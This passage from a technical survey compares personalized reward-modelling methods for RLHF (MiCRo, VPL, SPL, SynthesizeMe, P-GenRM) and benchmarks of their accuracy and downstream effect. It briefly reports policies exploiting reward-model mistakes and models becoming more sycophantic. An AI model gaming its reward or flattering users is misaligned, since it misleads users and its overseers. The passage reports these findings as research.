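This is the Hedge algorithm, which moves weight towards experts that have predicted well. The router then learns to output the target weights. Suppose two heads start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the choice. With τ = 1, their target weights are also 0.9 and 0.1. Shen and colleagues used τ = 0.001 on HelpSteer2, which raises each probability to the power of 1,000, so a head at 0.51 gets almost all the weight when the other is at 0.50.

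The router was trained on 50 context-labelled comparisons per attribute, for a total of 250 on HelpSteer2 and 450 on RPR. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The static mixture uses the same weights for every prompt, and ArmoRM is the fully supervised baseline.

| Model | Supervision | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | Plain comparisons | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| Static mixture | Plain comparisons | 76.0 | 78.4 |
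| ArmoRM | Over 500,000 attribute labels | 71.1 | 84.0 |
| MiCRo | Plain comparisons and 50 contexts per attribute | 78.3 | 82.2 |

MiCRo comes within two points of ArmoRM on RPR with far fewer labels, and beats it by seven points on HelpSteer2. Personalization explains little of the HelpSteer2 lead, because the single reward model also beats ArmoRM there by five points, probably because it was trained on pairs from the same dataset.

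The HelpSteer2 test also contains few conflicts, because every simulated user wants more of some attribute and nobody wants a short answer. On verbosity, MiCRo was less accurate than the single model (85.1% against 88.2%). RPR contains more conflicts. In that test, the single model learned to favour playful answers and correctly predicted only 33% of the choices about scientific rigour.

MiCRo seems to be worse at choosing heads than at learning them. On RPR, using the best head for each attribute gives an average of 92.1%, ten points above the router, though this figure is somewhat inflated because Shen and colleagues picked the best heads on the test data. More contexts helped on the three difficult attributes they examined. For linguistic creativity, MiCRo needed 150 contexts to outperform the single model.

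### When unlinked comparisons can reveal a mixture

MiCRo's first stage uses unlinked comparisons, which don't record who made which choice. Such data can't always reveal the groups. In the example of cited sources, an even split looked like indifference, and the same can happen with whole reward functions. If half of a population has the reward function r and the other half has −r, every answer wins half of its comparisons, since ½σ(Δ) + ½σ(−Δ) = ½ for any score gap Δ. In that case, no number of unlinked comparisons can show what divides the two halves.

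An uneven split in preferences leaves some evidence of itself if people compare three or more answers to the same prompt. Suppose 70% of people prefer short to medium and medium to long, each by a score gap of 2.2, and the other 30% have the reverse preferences. Short then beats medium 66% of the time, as medium does long. A single Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of 0.66 to each step, so it must predict a gap of 1.33 between short and long, or a 79% win rate. The true rate is 69.5%, because short can't beat long more often than the majority's 70% share, so no single Bradley–Terry model fits these choices.

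The evidence gets weaker when the reward gaps are small. If a share π of people has a reward gap of Δ between the two answers and the rest have −Δ, the first answer wins with probability ½ + (π − ½) tanh(Δ/2). For small Δ, this depends almost entirely on the product (π − ½)Δ. A 70/30 split with a gap of 1 gives 59.2%, and a 90/10 split with a gap of 0.5 gives 59.8%. Telling these two cases apart reliably would take about 30,000 choices on that pair of answers.

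Even with perfect data, different mixtures of preferences can give the same result for every pairwise comparison. In one population, half of the people rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every comparison is a tie in both populations, although everyone's middle choice is B in the first and A in the second. A full ranking from one person would distinguish the two populations. This is an instance of Qin and colleagues' result from the first section.

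Linking two choices by the same person also solves the problem. Everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C in the population where B is the middle choice, but picks C over B in the other population. Without such links, Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning can estimate how widely people's scores for an answer vary, but it can't predict a particular user's score, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.

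MiCRo can sometimes get around the limit because its weights depend on the prompt. If most comparisons about funny answers come with requests for jokes, the prompt provides some of the information a label would. Decomposed Reward Models take directions from the answers and then weight them using a user's own comparisons, without trying to recover the population's preferences.

### Encoding a person's choices as a vector

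Variational preference learning (VPL), the method Poddar and colleagues propose, trains a network to turn several comparisons by one person into a vector z.

1. A frozen language model computes embeddings for a few of the person's comparisons.
2. An encoder combines them into a normal distribution over z, with mean μ and variance σ² for each number in the vector.
3. The system draws z from this distribution, and the reward model scores answers with r(x, y, z).
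4. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximize E[ln P(choice | z)] − β · KL(q(z) ‖ N(0, I)).

Here q(z) is the encoder's distribution and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution, the same for everyone. KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that distance. The penalty keeps the encoder from memorizing each person. Handling a new user takes only the first three steps, whereas LoRe and PReF have to fit new weights for each one.

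Poddar and colleagues simulated users with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers on four attributes. One kind of user always picked the more helpful answer and another the more honest one, and they removed pairs on which the two agreed. With Llama 2 7B, VPL predicted 76.4% of choices and an ordinary reward model predicted 47.2%. With four kinds of user and the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The Llama version inferred each user's type from a fixed pool of only 16 comparisons, so it could learn what a choice in each one implied about the user.

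The number of comparisons a real person would need to judge depends on how often the comparisons divide people. If two kinds of user each pick their own side 90% of the time, three divisive comparisons identify the user's kind 97% of the time. If only one comparison in ten is divisive, the user has to judge about 30 to reach three divisive ones. The encoder's uncertainty about z can help to choose more informative comparisons, and in simulated robot tasks this let VPL reach the same performance with half as many.

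### When the model ignores the vector

The KL penalty is zero if the encoder produces the same standard normal distribution for every user, which makes z pure noise. Noise doesn't help the reward model predict choices, so the model learns to ignore z, and the encoder then gets no training signal to make z informative. Training can get stuck in this state and produce an ordinary pooled reward model, a failure called posterior collapse. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports this failure in VPL. It suggests that the collapse happens because choices between long texts are hard to compress into a vector, and because the reward model can predict many choices from the prompt and answers alone.

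Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), uses an imaginary opposite for each user.

1. It reverses all of the user's choices and gives the encoder both versions.
2. It adds a penalty, ½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + (η/2)(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)), where ℓ is the logarithm of the variance and η balances the two terms. The penalty is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction.
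3. It passes z through further transformations, so that its distribution can have a more complicated shape than a normal one. It separates the information that changes under the reversal from the information that doesn't, and uses the first to shift z and the second to rescale it.
4. The reward model adjusts how strongly z affects the score for each user.

The penalty in the first term is largest when the encoder gives a user and the user's opposite the same mean. But this penalty alone doesn't make the encoder give different real users different means, because it would be zero if every real user had the mean μ and every imaginary opposite had the mean −μ.

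To check for collapse, Kim and Kim measured the percentage of active units, which are the numbers in z whose mean varies noticeably between users. With four kinds of UltraFeedback user, VPL had 0% active units for both base models and all three values of β they tried. SPL had 77% to 96%, and its training took less than 2% more GPU time. The next table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

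| Kinds of user | Base model | Ordinary reward model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Llama 3B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| Two | Llama 8B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| Four | Llama 3B | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| Four | Llama 8B | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

The ordinary reward model already predicts 62% of choices here, against roughly half in Poddar and colleagues' original test with two kinds of user, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. In the table, SPL's accuracy is about one percentage point higher than the ordinary model's with two kinds of user and almost five points higher with four.

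With two kinds of user, VPL had about 90% active units at the value of β in the table, but it was no more accurate than the ordinary model. A vector can evidently vary between users without containing anything useful about their preferences. VPL also collapsed when β was ten times smaller, although a weaker penalty should make z easier to use. This suggests that the penalty was not the main cause of the collapse, and fits Kim and Kim's explanation better.

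### Describing the user in words

A language model can also infer a person's preferences by reading their choices and writing down what the choices have in common. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh et al., 2025) does this in three steps.

1. The language model reads a past prompt and its two answers, guesses which answer the user preferred, and explains why. The method keeps an explanation only if the guess was right. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other comparisons by the same user.
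2. The language model turns these explanations into a persona, a short description of the user.
3. The method repeats the first step with the persona in the prompt, to find the most helpful past comparisons to include as examples.

The persona and the examples then go into the prompt of a language model judge or a trained reward model. Checking explanations against a user's other choices is sensible, but users supply few choices to check against. With three comparisons, a set of explanations that predicts no better than chance has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. With ten such sets, the chance that at least one gets all three right is 74% if their predictions are independent.

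Ryan and colleagues tested the method on real people's choices. Their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, covers 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants with at least five comparisons each. They kept questions that GPT-4o-mini rated as open to personalization, and pairs on which five language model judges disagreed. This filtering makes the test hard, and an unaided judge scores close to chance.

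With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, SynthesizeMe raised accuracy from 53.7% to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.8% to 55.2% on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, a 70-billion-parameter judge benefited from examples of the user's past choices but not from the persona describing them. Its accuracy was 56.7% with no information about the user, 53.7% with the persona alone, and 62.0% with the examples, whether or not the persona was included.

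Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed *P-GenRM* at Alibaba. It writes a new description and scoring scheme for each question, because preferences can change with the task. Training has three stages.

1. OpenAI's o3 reads a user's past choices and stated preferences. It writes a persona and a list of weighted criteria, then scores both answers. P-GenRM trains on the examples that survive a filter.
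2. P-GenRM sees only past choices and practises by reinforcement learning. It earns 1 point if the answer the user chose scores higher, and up to 0.5 more if a language model judge finds that the criteria cover the user's stated preferences. Where a user stated none, the researchers use synthetic ones.
3. Training continues with a growing share of difficult examples, and only the correct choice earns a reward.

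To score a response, P-GenRM can write several scoring schemes and average their scores. It can also add schemes based on the histories of similar users, whom it finds by sorting users into 50 clusters. Zhang and colleagues compared it with other methods on PersonalRewardBench. All the models in the table use Llama 3.1 8B. Standard errors are about 2 points for Chatbot Arena and 1 point for PRISM.

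| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the user | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| VPL | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| PAL | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM, one scheme | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, 16 schemes and 8 from similar users | 75.9 | 68.1 |

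The ordinary reward model, which ignores who is asking, beats VPL, PAL and Group Preference Optimization by 5 to 10 points. This agrees with Eldagla and colleagues' finding that such models mostly learn the population's average preference. SynthesizeMe's effect on the trained reward model is within the margin of error on both datasets.

P-GenRM with one scheme beats the ordinary model by 5.5 and 2.0 points. Some of that gain could come from reasoning in text before scoring, or from o3's examples. But when P-GenRM used eight schemes from similar users and none from the user's own history, its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. This is some of the better evidence that a real person's history contains information that other people's histories lack. That information may not reflect a lasting taste, though, since past choices can also come from earlier turns of the same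 conversation.

### Supervision that remains

The next table lists what each method does not need and what it still needs. VPL and SPL share a row because they use the same data.

| Method | No longer needed | Still needed for training | Needed from a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed Reward Models | Attribute ratings, group labels and user identifiers | Unlinked comparisons and a pretrained embedding model | 5 to 15 comparisons |
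| MiCRo | User identifiers, and attribute ratings for most comparisons | Unlinked comparisons, plus 50 with a written context per attribute | A written context |
| VPL and SPL | Attribute ratings and group labels | Several comparisons linked to each person | Several comparisons |
| SynthesizeMe | Attribute ratings and group labels | Linked comparisons from some users, to improve the prompt that writes personas | Usually 5 to 15 comparisons |
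| P-GenRM | Attribute ratings and group labels, and stated preferences after training | Linked comparisons, stated or synthetic preferences, and o3's examples | Past comparisons |

Linking comparisons is often easy, because a developer who collects them in batches already knows which came from the same person. But the link is still a label, and many public preference datasets omit it. MiCRo's contexts are closer to the attribute labels the method was meant to replace. Shen and colleagues used the annotation guidelines to write one context for each HelpSteer2 attribute, so someone had to list the attributes first.

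The "binary" training data that Shen and colleagues built from HelpSteer2 also depend on attribute ratings. They turned each pair of answers into a separate comparison for every attribute on which the ratings differed, then left out of training the pairs on which all the attributes agreed.

After training on preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary comparisons, MiCRo scored 81.1% on RPR and the single model scored 80.0%. After training on the HelpSteer2 data, they scored 81.3% and 77.5%. MiCRo's advantage was smaller with preference-700K, which is the kind of data developers are most likely to have.

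In the test sets for Decomposed Reward Models, MiCRo, VPL and SPL, most of the "users" are likewise attributes or criteria. Success on these tests shows that a method can recover distinctions somebody had already listed, but not that it can find new ones. PersonalRewardBench avoids this problem by using real people's choices, and the improvements on it are smaller.

Labels also remain useful when a model can infer preferences. Zhang and colleagues gave o3 different kinds of information about the participants in a 15% sample of PRISM. Accuracy was 62.4% with no information, 64.0% with a persona that o3 inferred, and 64.2% with the participant's own written requirements for an AI system. It was 66.2% with a persona, those requirements and the participant's own attribute weights combined. The differences are small and come from one sample, but they suggest that people can provide information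 that a model doesn't infer from their choices.

### Naming and correcting what the model inferred

A user can see that a verbosity weight is wrong and change it, but the directions that PCA finds have no names until researchers test each head on labelled data. With Gemma, Luo and colleagues' direction 9 predicted 96.4% of choices about humour, far above the roughly 64% that the best of 100 heads would reach by guessing at random on about 84 pairs. But direction 9 also tied for best on user-friendliness, so even a successful test doesn't give it a single name. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the heads one by one.

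MiCRo's heads have the same problem. On RPR, one head was right about clarity 100% of the time and scientific rigour 95%, but about creativity only 33% and humour 35%. Another scored 28% on clarity and 21% on scientific rigour, but 90% on creativity and 95% on humour. Most of the ten heads resemble one of these two, so they seem to have mainly learned a broad contrast between sober and playful answers rather than ten separate preferences. Shen and colleagues suggest testing heads on safety datasets and switching off any that favour harmful answers. This test is useful, but it requires labelled data, and switching off a head affects everyone who uses it.

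The numbers in VPL's vector have no fixed meaning. Rotating every user's vector and adjusting the reward model to undo the rotation leaves the predictions and the KL penalty unchanged, so training doesn't tie the third number, for example, to length or formality. A user who disagrees with the result can correct it only by making more choices.

Personas and scoring schemes are much easier to inspect. Zhang, Lin and Wu promise "interpretable, auditable rewards" in their conference slides, *P-GenRM*, and a user can read a line such as "prefers short answers" and delete it. A persona may also include something the user never disclosed, such as their religion. Users who are shown the persona can remove that detail, but by then the system has inferred sensitive personal data.

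Editing the text may not change the scores. When the prompt included past choices, the 70-billion-parameter judge in Ryan and colleagues' test was equally accurate on Chatbot Arena with and without the persona. A judge could keep following those choices after the user had corrected the persona. With P-GenRM's most accurate setting, the user would have 24 scoring schemes to review, eight of them inferred from other people. A developer could test whether corrections work by reversing one line of a persona and checking that the scores change for the answers that line concerns and stay the same for the rest.

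## Whether accurate personalized reward models give users better answers

A reward model's held-out accuracy measures how well it predicts a user's choices. Researchers separately measure whether the model can steer a policy towards answers that suit the user, and whether the user is more satisfied with the result.

| Question | Usual measurement | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model predict the user's choices? | Held-out accuracy on pairs of existing answers | Answers the policy has yet to write |
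| Does the reward improve what the policy writes? | A judge's score for the steered answers, or their similarity to text the user wrote | The user's own opinion of the answers |
| Is the user more satisfied? | The user's blind choice between a personalized answer and a generic one | Effects that appear only after longer use |

An accurate reward model can still select bad answers, even from a fixed set. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the reward model ranks the worst one first but puts the other 15 in exactly the user's order. It ranks 105 of the 120 pairs correctly, or 87.5%, yet best-of-16 sampling gives the user the worst answer. A model that always ranks the best answer first and orders the other 15 at random gets only about 56% of pairs right, but best-of-16 sampling with that model always gives the user the best answer.

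### Prediction when the model doesn't know the user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 2,830 questions in the LaMP-QA dataset, each written by a different person. For every question, the dataset lists what that person wants an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" answer that covers these points and a "rejected" answer that avoids them. For one person's dilemma at work, for example, the points included communication with a supervisor. The chosen answer recommended a structured conversation, and the rejected one kept to technical matters.

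Ma and colleagues conclude that the chosen and rejected answers differ only in how well they suit the person, and their human ratings mostly support this. On a scale from 1 to 5, chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for covering the person's points, while rejected answers averaged 1.4 to 1.5. But rejected answers also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness, so a model can do better than chance by picking the answer most people would find more helpful.

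Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 75.9% in one of the three subject areas. The main experiment gave the models only the question and the answers, so it did not test how well a model uses information about a person. When Gemini also received the list of points, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. That upper bound is a little high, because Gemini had written the answers from the same lists.

Larger models did not reliably score higher. Averaged over the three areas, InternLM2 reward models with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters scored 54.4%, 70.9% and 65.9%. The Skywork models with 1, 3 and 8 billion scored 66.9%, 66.8% and 68.5%. A larger model may be better at predicting what people generally like, but it can't predict what one unknown person wants.

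The team also trained five reward models on Chatbot Arena data, with and without a text describing the user. The table gives their average accuracy in percent.

| Method | 3B, no description | 3B, description | 8B, no description | 8B, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 59.9 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 64.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
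| VPL | 54.9 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| PAL | 58.6 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 55.3 |

The description changed accuracy by about two points in most cases, and sometimes lowered it. These figures are weak evidence of how well the methods work as designed. VPL normally infers a user's vector from several of that user's comparisons, but this benchmark has only one question per person, so the adapted version used a written profile instead.

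Adding a user's history to the input of existing reward models lowered their accuracy. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy returned to its original level and often rose above it.

### Prediction from a written persona

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives models a description of the user from the start. Its 8,298 pairs of answers concern 200 invented people, whose profiles include an occupation, personality and habits. Some questions are specific to the person and others are general. Nine annotators chose the answer that was most helpful and best suited the person. In easy pairs, one answer suits the person and the other is generic or unsuitable. Medium and hard pairs contain two similar answers, and pairs were classed as hard when annotators agreed less.

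This table averages the published accuracies of seven reward models and ten chat models.

| Questions | Difficulty | Reward models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the person | Easy | 76.6 | 88.9 |
| Specific to the person | Medium | 71.3 | 73.7 |
| Specific to the person | Hard | 66.2 | 66.9 |
| General | Easy | 85.0 | 88.7 |
| General | Medium | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| General | Hard | 65.5 | 68.2 |

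Reward models lag behind chat models on questions specific to the person, but nearly all of the lag is in the easy pairs. Training on pooled choices may have led them to favour answers that suit most people, and in many easy pairs the wrong answer is one of these. ArmoRM scored only 54.2% on the easy pairs. The strongest reward model scored 76.1% on all the specific questions, within two points of the best chat model.

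Model size helped more here than in Personalized RewardBench. Qwen2.5 chat models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 67.3%, 72.8% and 75.2% on the specific questions, perhaps because they were given a persona. Models given fragments retrieved from the persona's history did about as well as models given nothing and worse than models given the full profile. In EVALUESTEER, judges also did best when someone had already picked out the relevant preferences.

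The annotators judged answers on behalf of invented people. The benchmark also excludes pairs of similar answers on which the annotators agreed too little, so it leaves out cases where it is unclear which answer a persona would prefer. In some of those cases, a real user might have known immediately.

### Eight methods on the same data

Neither benchmark includes past choices by its test users for a model to learn from. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 2 7B to compare eight methods on three datasets that include such choices. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest per-user accuracy of always predicting the majority's choice.

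| Data | Users | Pairs on which at least one user disagrees | Accuracy of the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 6 simulated preferences | 100% | 51% to 59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models acting as users | 87% | 33% to 93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 human annotators | 49% | 81% to 87% |

A reward model that learns a vector for each user, as P-RLHF does, was the most accurate on all three datasets. Training a separate reward model for each user came second, at most 6% behind. Where users strongly disagreed, accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods. On the human annotators' choices, all methods performed about equally well except one that put a user's past choices in the prompt, which did worse.

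More data helped only the methods that had begun to learn individual preferences. Group Preference Optimization and a model with the user's code in its prompt learned almost nothing about individuals on Personalized Soups, and extra comparisons did not improve them. But Group Preference Optimization was the best method for new users on Personal-LLM. With 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user, it came close to individual models trained on about 100,000. This result may not carry over to people, because the users in Personal-LLM were reward models and even 30 comparisons is more than the median PRISM participant supplied.

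A method can have high average accuracy and still fail for unusual users. In Personal-LLM, one of the eight users agreed with the majority's choice only 33% of the time. The pooled model did poorly for this user, and the individual model did well. The shared model with user vectors had the best average accuracy, but for this user it fell between the other two.

Personalization can also make a reward model's general judgments less accurate. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model on individual users' choices and retested it on RewardBench. Fine-tuning on the two simulated datasets lowered its safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%. Fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries caused little loss, so narrow training data can't fully explain the drop. A likelier explanation is that learning unusual preferences requires larger changes to the model. The experiment tested only the reward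 model's judgments, not whether a policy trained on it would become less safe. However, the language models adapted to political groups in an earlier section did become either more or less sycophantic.

### When the reward guides the writing

Training a policy for every user is expensive. A cheaper option is reward-guided decoding, which leaves the policy unchanged and uses the reward to choose each token. The policy proposes its most probable next tokens, and the system picks the token v with the highest value of

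log π(v | x, y_<t) + λ r(x, y_<t, v).

Here π is the policy's probability, y_<t is the answer so far, r is the user's reward, and λ is the weight on that reward. If the policy gives "Hi" a probability of 0.6 and "Dear" 0.3, it would normally write "Hi". If the reward is 0 for "Hi" and 1 for "Dear", and λ is 1, the values are −0.51 for "Hi" and −0.20 for "Dear", so the system writes "Dear".

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, asked whether more accurate reward models give users better answers. They measured reward accuracy in the usual way, along with policy accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the combined decoding score is higher for the answer the user chose. They also compared newly generated text with text the user had written.

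Kendall's τ between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31 on Reddit summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of reward models that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.31 therefore means that the more accurate of two reward models also gives the better policy accuracy about 65% of the time.

LoRe worked well on the Reddit data, where users differ in a simple matter of style. It predicted 82.6% of choices and reached a policy accuracy of 81%, compared with 62% to 65% for the unguided policy. On PRISM, no personalized method predicted choices as well as a pooled reward model, which scored 64.5% over the full test set, compared with 62.7% for the best personalized method. Rezk and colleagues also report that VPL had higher policy accuracy than the pooled model, but that test used one pair from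 each of 139 users, and the difference is smaller than the standard error of about 4 points.

The team built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles to test the writing itself. The policy reads an abstract and writes a title, which is compared with the author's own using ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words the two share. These are the results for a policy with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
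|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | – | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0 | 69.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 71.0 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0 | 66.5 | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 70.0 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 67.8 | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 74.7 | 47.4 |
| Relevant examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

The pooled model and LoRe differed by 19 points in reward accuracy but produced equally good titles. The two versions of LoRe had similar accuracy but produced titles of different quality. Across all the methods, τ between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative at every policy size, from −0.11 to −0.15. There were only about ten methods, and the two worst ROUGE-1 scores varied greatly between runs, so the negative sign probably means little. Even so, accuracy seems a poor basis for choosing a reward model for this task.

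Putting eight relevant past examples from the author in the prompt beat the best reward-guided method by 2.9 points with the 7-billion-parameter policy and by 1.7 with a 3-billion one. With smaller policies, the reward-guided method did better, and at half a billion parameters the examples made titles worse than no personalization. This may explain why past choices in the prompt helped so little in Dong and colleagues' test with an older model, though predicting a choice is also a different task from writing a title.

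Pref-LaMP has weaknesses as a test of preferences. The rejected title in each pair comes from a similar paper, so a model can often identify the right one from its subject, without any information about the author's style. That would explain how the pooled model reached 85%. Similarity to the author's own title is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction, because the author might prefer a suggested one. The experiments test only one way of steering, reward-guided decoding, which has to score unfinished answers that most reward models never see in training. Reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling might use the same rewards better.

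The study also shows that an evaluation can mislead when the same reward model guides the writing and scores the result. The pooled model scored 99.9% of the 7-billion-parameter policy's titles as improved, but ROUGE-1 rose by only half a point. An outside judge or a person has to make the comparison.

Ma and colleagues used six general reward models for best-of-16 sampling and reinforcement learning, and a separate language model judged the resulting answers. They ranked the reward models by accuracy on their benchmark and by the quality of these answers. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Neither is statistically significant, which with six models requires a correlation of about 0.89, although Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. The smallest InternLM2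 model was the least accurate of the six but led to the second-best answers in both tests.

The reinforcement learning runs had no penalty for drifting from the original policy, and some of the trained policies scored far below it, presumably because they exploited the reward model's mistakes. The reward models' input also did not identify the user. The test therefore measures whether general rewards happen to produce answers that suit individuals, and leaves open whether personalized rewards would.

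### Whether people prefer the personalized answer

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used 550 real conversations from 50 users of a public chatbot. They divided personalization into three steps: inferring facts and preferences from past conversations, deciding which ones matter for a new prompt, and writing the answer. Three hired annotators checked each step.

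The models made mistakes before they started writing answers. Annotators doubted or rejected 22% more of the inferences from real conversations than of those from synthetic ones. The most common mistake was overgeneralizing, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Annotators marked about 20% of the inferences as relevant to a given prompt, while the language models marked 40% to 60%.

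In the last step, five models wrote answers using only what most annotators considered relevant. The annotators compared these with generic answers on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is a strong preference for the personalized answer. They rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones, but the average rating was 3.18, so personalization helped slightly overall. Language models judging the same answers gave average ratings from 3.41 to 4.02. Several open models gave higher ratings when an answer mentioned something about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but such mentions had little effect on the annotators' ratings.

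Zhang and colleagues then trained small reward models on the human ratings. The models' predictions had a Spearman correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings. A perfect model of what the raters have in common could reach a correlation of about 0.77 with the average of three raters. The annotators' ratings correlated at 0.325 with one another, so by the Spearman–Brown formula an average of three has a reliability of 0.59, and the highest correlation such a model could reach is √0.59. The training data came from only 80 pairs of answers, and more data might bring the correlation closer to 0.77.

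None of this measures a user's own satisfaction. The annotators did not know the 50 users, and the reward models predicted the annotators' combined ratings rather than any one person's. PReF's test with 28 volunteers comes closer because the volunteers judged answers adapted to their own choices, but it had no control in which they judged answers adapted to somebody else.

### What simulated users can show

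Simulated users have known preferences, cost little and can answer any number of questions. Researchers can therefore check whether a method recovers those preferences, how many comparisons it needs, and which kinds of disagreement make it fail. A method that fails with simple, consistent users is unlikely to succeed with real ones, but success shows only that the method would work for people who resemble the simulated users.

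A small calculation shows why the gains tend to be larger in simulations. Suppose a share m of users prefers the more popular answer, and everyone picks the answer they prefer with probability q. Someone who knows each user's preference predicts choices with accuracy q. Always predicting the popular answer has accuracy mq + (1 − m)(1 − q). The most that personalization can add is the difference,

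(1 − m)(2q − 1).

Simulated users never make mistakes, so q is 1, and researchers often divide them evenly, so m is 0.5. Personalization can then add 50 percentage points. If 85% of real people prefer the same answer and everyone picks the one they prefer 80% of the time, personalization can add at most 9 points, and errors in estimating the preferences would reduce that gain.

Dong and colleagues' datasets fit this pattern. For the users in Personalized Soups, predicting the majority's choice is right at most 59% of the time, which leaves at least 41 percentage points to gain. For the Reddit annotators, it is right 81% to 87% of the time, which leaves 13 to 19 points even if the annotators never contradict themselves. They surely do sometimes, but nobody asked them to judge the same pairs twice, so we don't know how often.

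Simulated users' preferences are also easier to represent, because a simulated user often follows the formula the method assumes or applies one rule to every question. The same language model may write the answers, label them and judge the result, so its quirks are treated as user preferences at every step. Reward Basis Decomposition found large personal differences among simulated users but no measurable differences among Community Alignment's human annotators.

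Simulated results can also be too low. A persona lists a few traits, while a real person can explain what they meant, correct a wrong guess or ask a follow-up question. No benchmark in this section lets the user do any of this.

### Which comparisons are like for like

Experiments that compare methods with and without a label should use the same base model, training comparisons and test users for both, but few do.

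| Comparison | What the methods share | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic labels and user identifiers, by Orlikowski and colleagues | Model, annotators and texts | Which label predicts ratings better, though not choices between answers |
| User vectors, VPL and Group Preference Optimization, by Dong and colleagues | Base model and users' comparisons | Whether to store a vector for each user or infer preferences from examples |
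| Pooled model, LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL, by Rezk and colleagues | Base model and users' comparisons | Whether personal rewards improve on a pooled one |
| ArmoRM and MiCRo, by Shen and colleagues | Test pairs | Little about attribute labels, because the size and training data also differ |
| General and personalized models, by Ma and colleagues | Test pairs | Little about personalization, for the same reason |

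Every personalized method tested by Dong and colleagues and by Rezk and colleagues uses preference comparisons linked to a user. Both studies are fair tests of different ways to use that link, but they can't show what attribute ratings or group labels would have added.

PRISM would allow a more complete comparison because it has both participant identifiers and demographic profiles. A language model could rate the answers on attributes, and a researcher could train one base model on the same choices four times: with attribute weights, with identifiers, with group labels and with no label. Comparing satisfaction as well would require the participants to return and judge answers written with each model.
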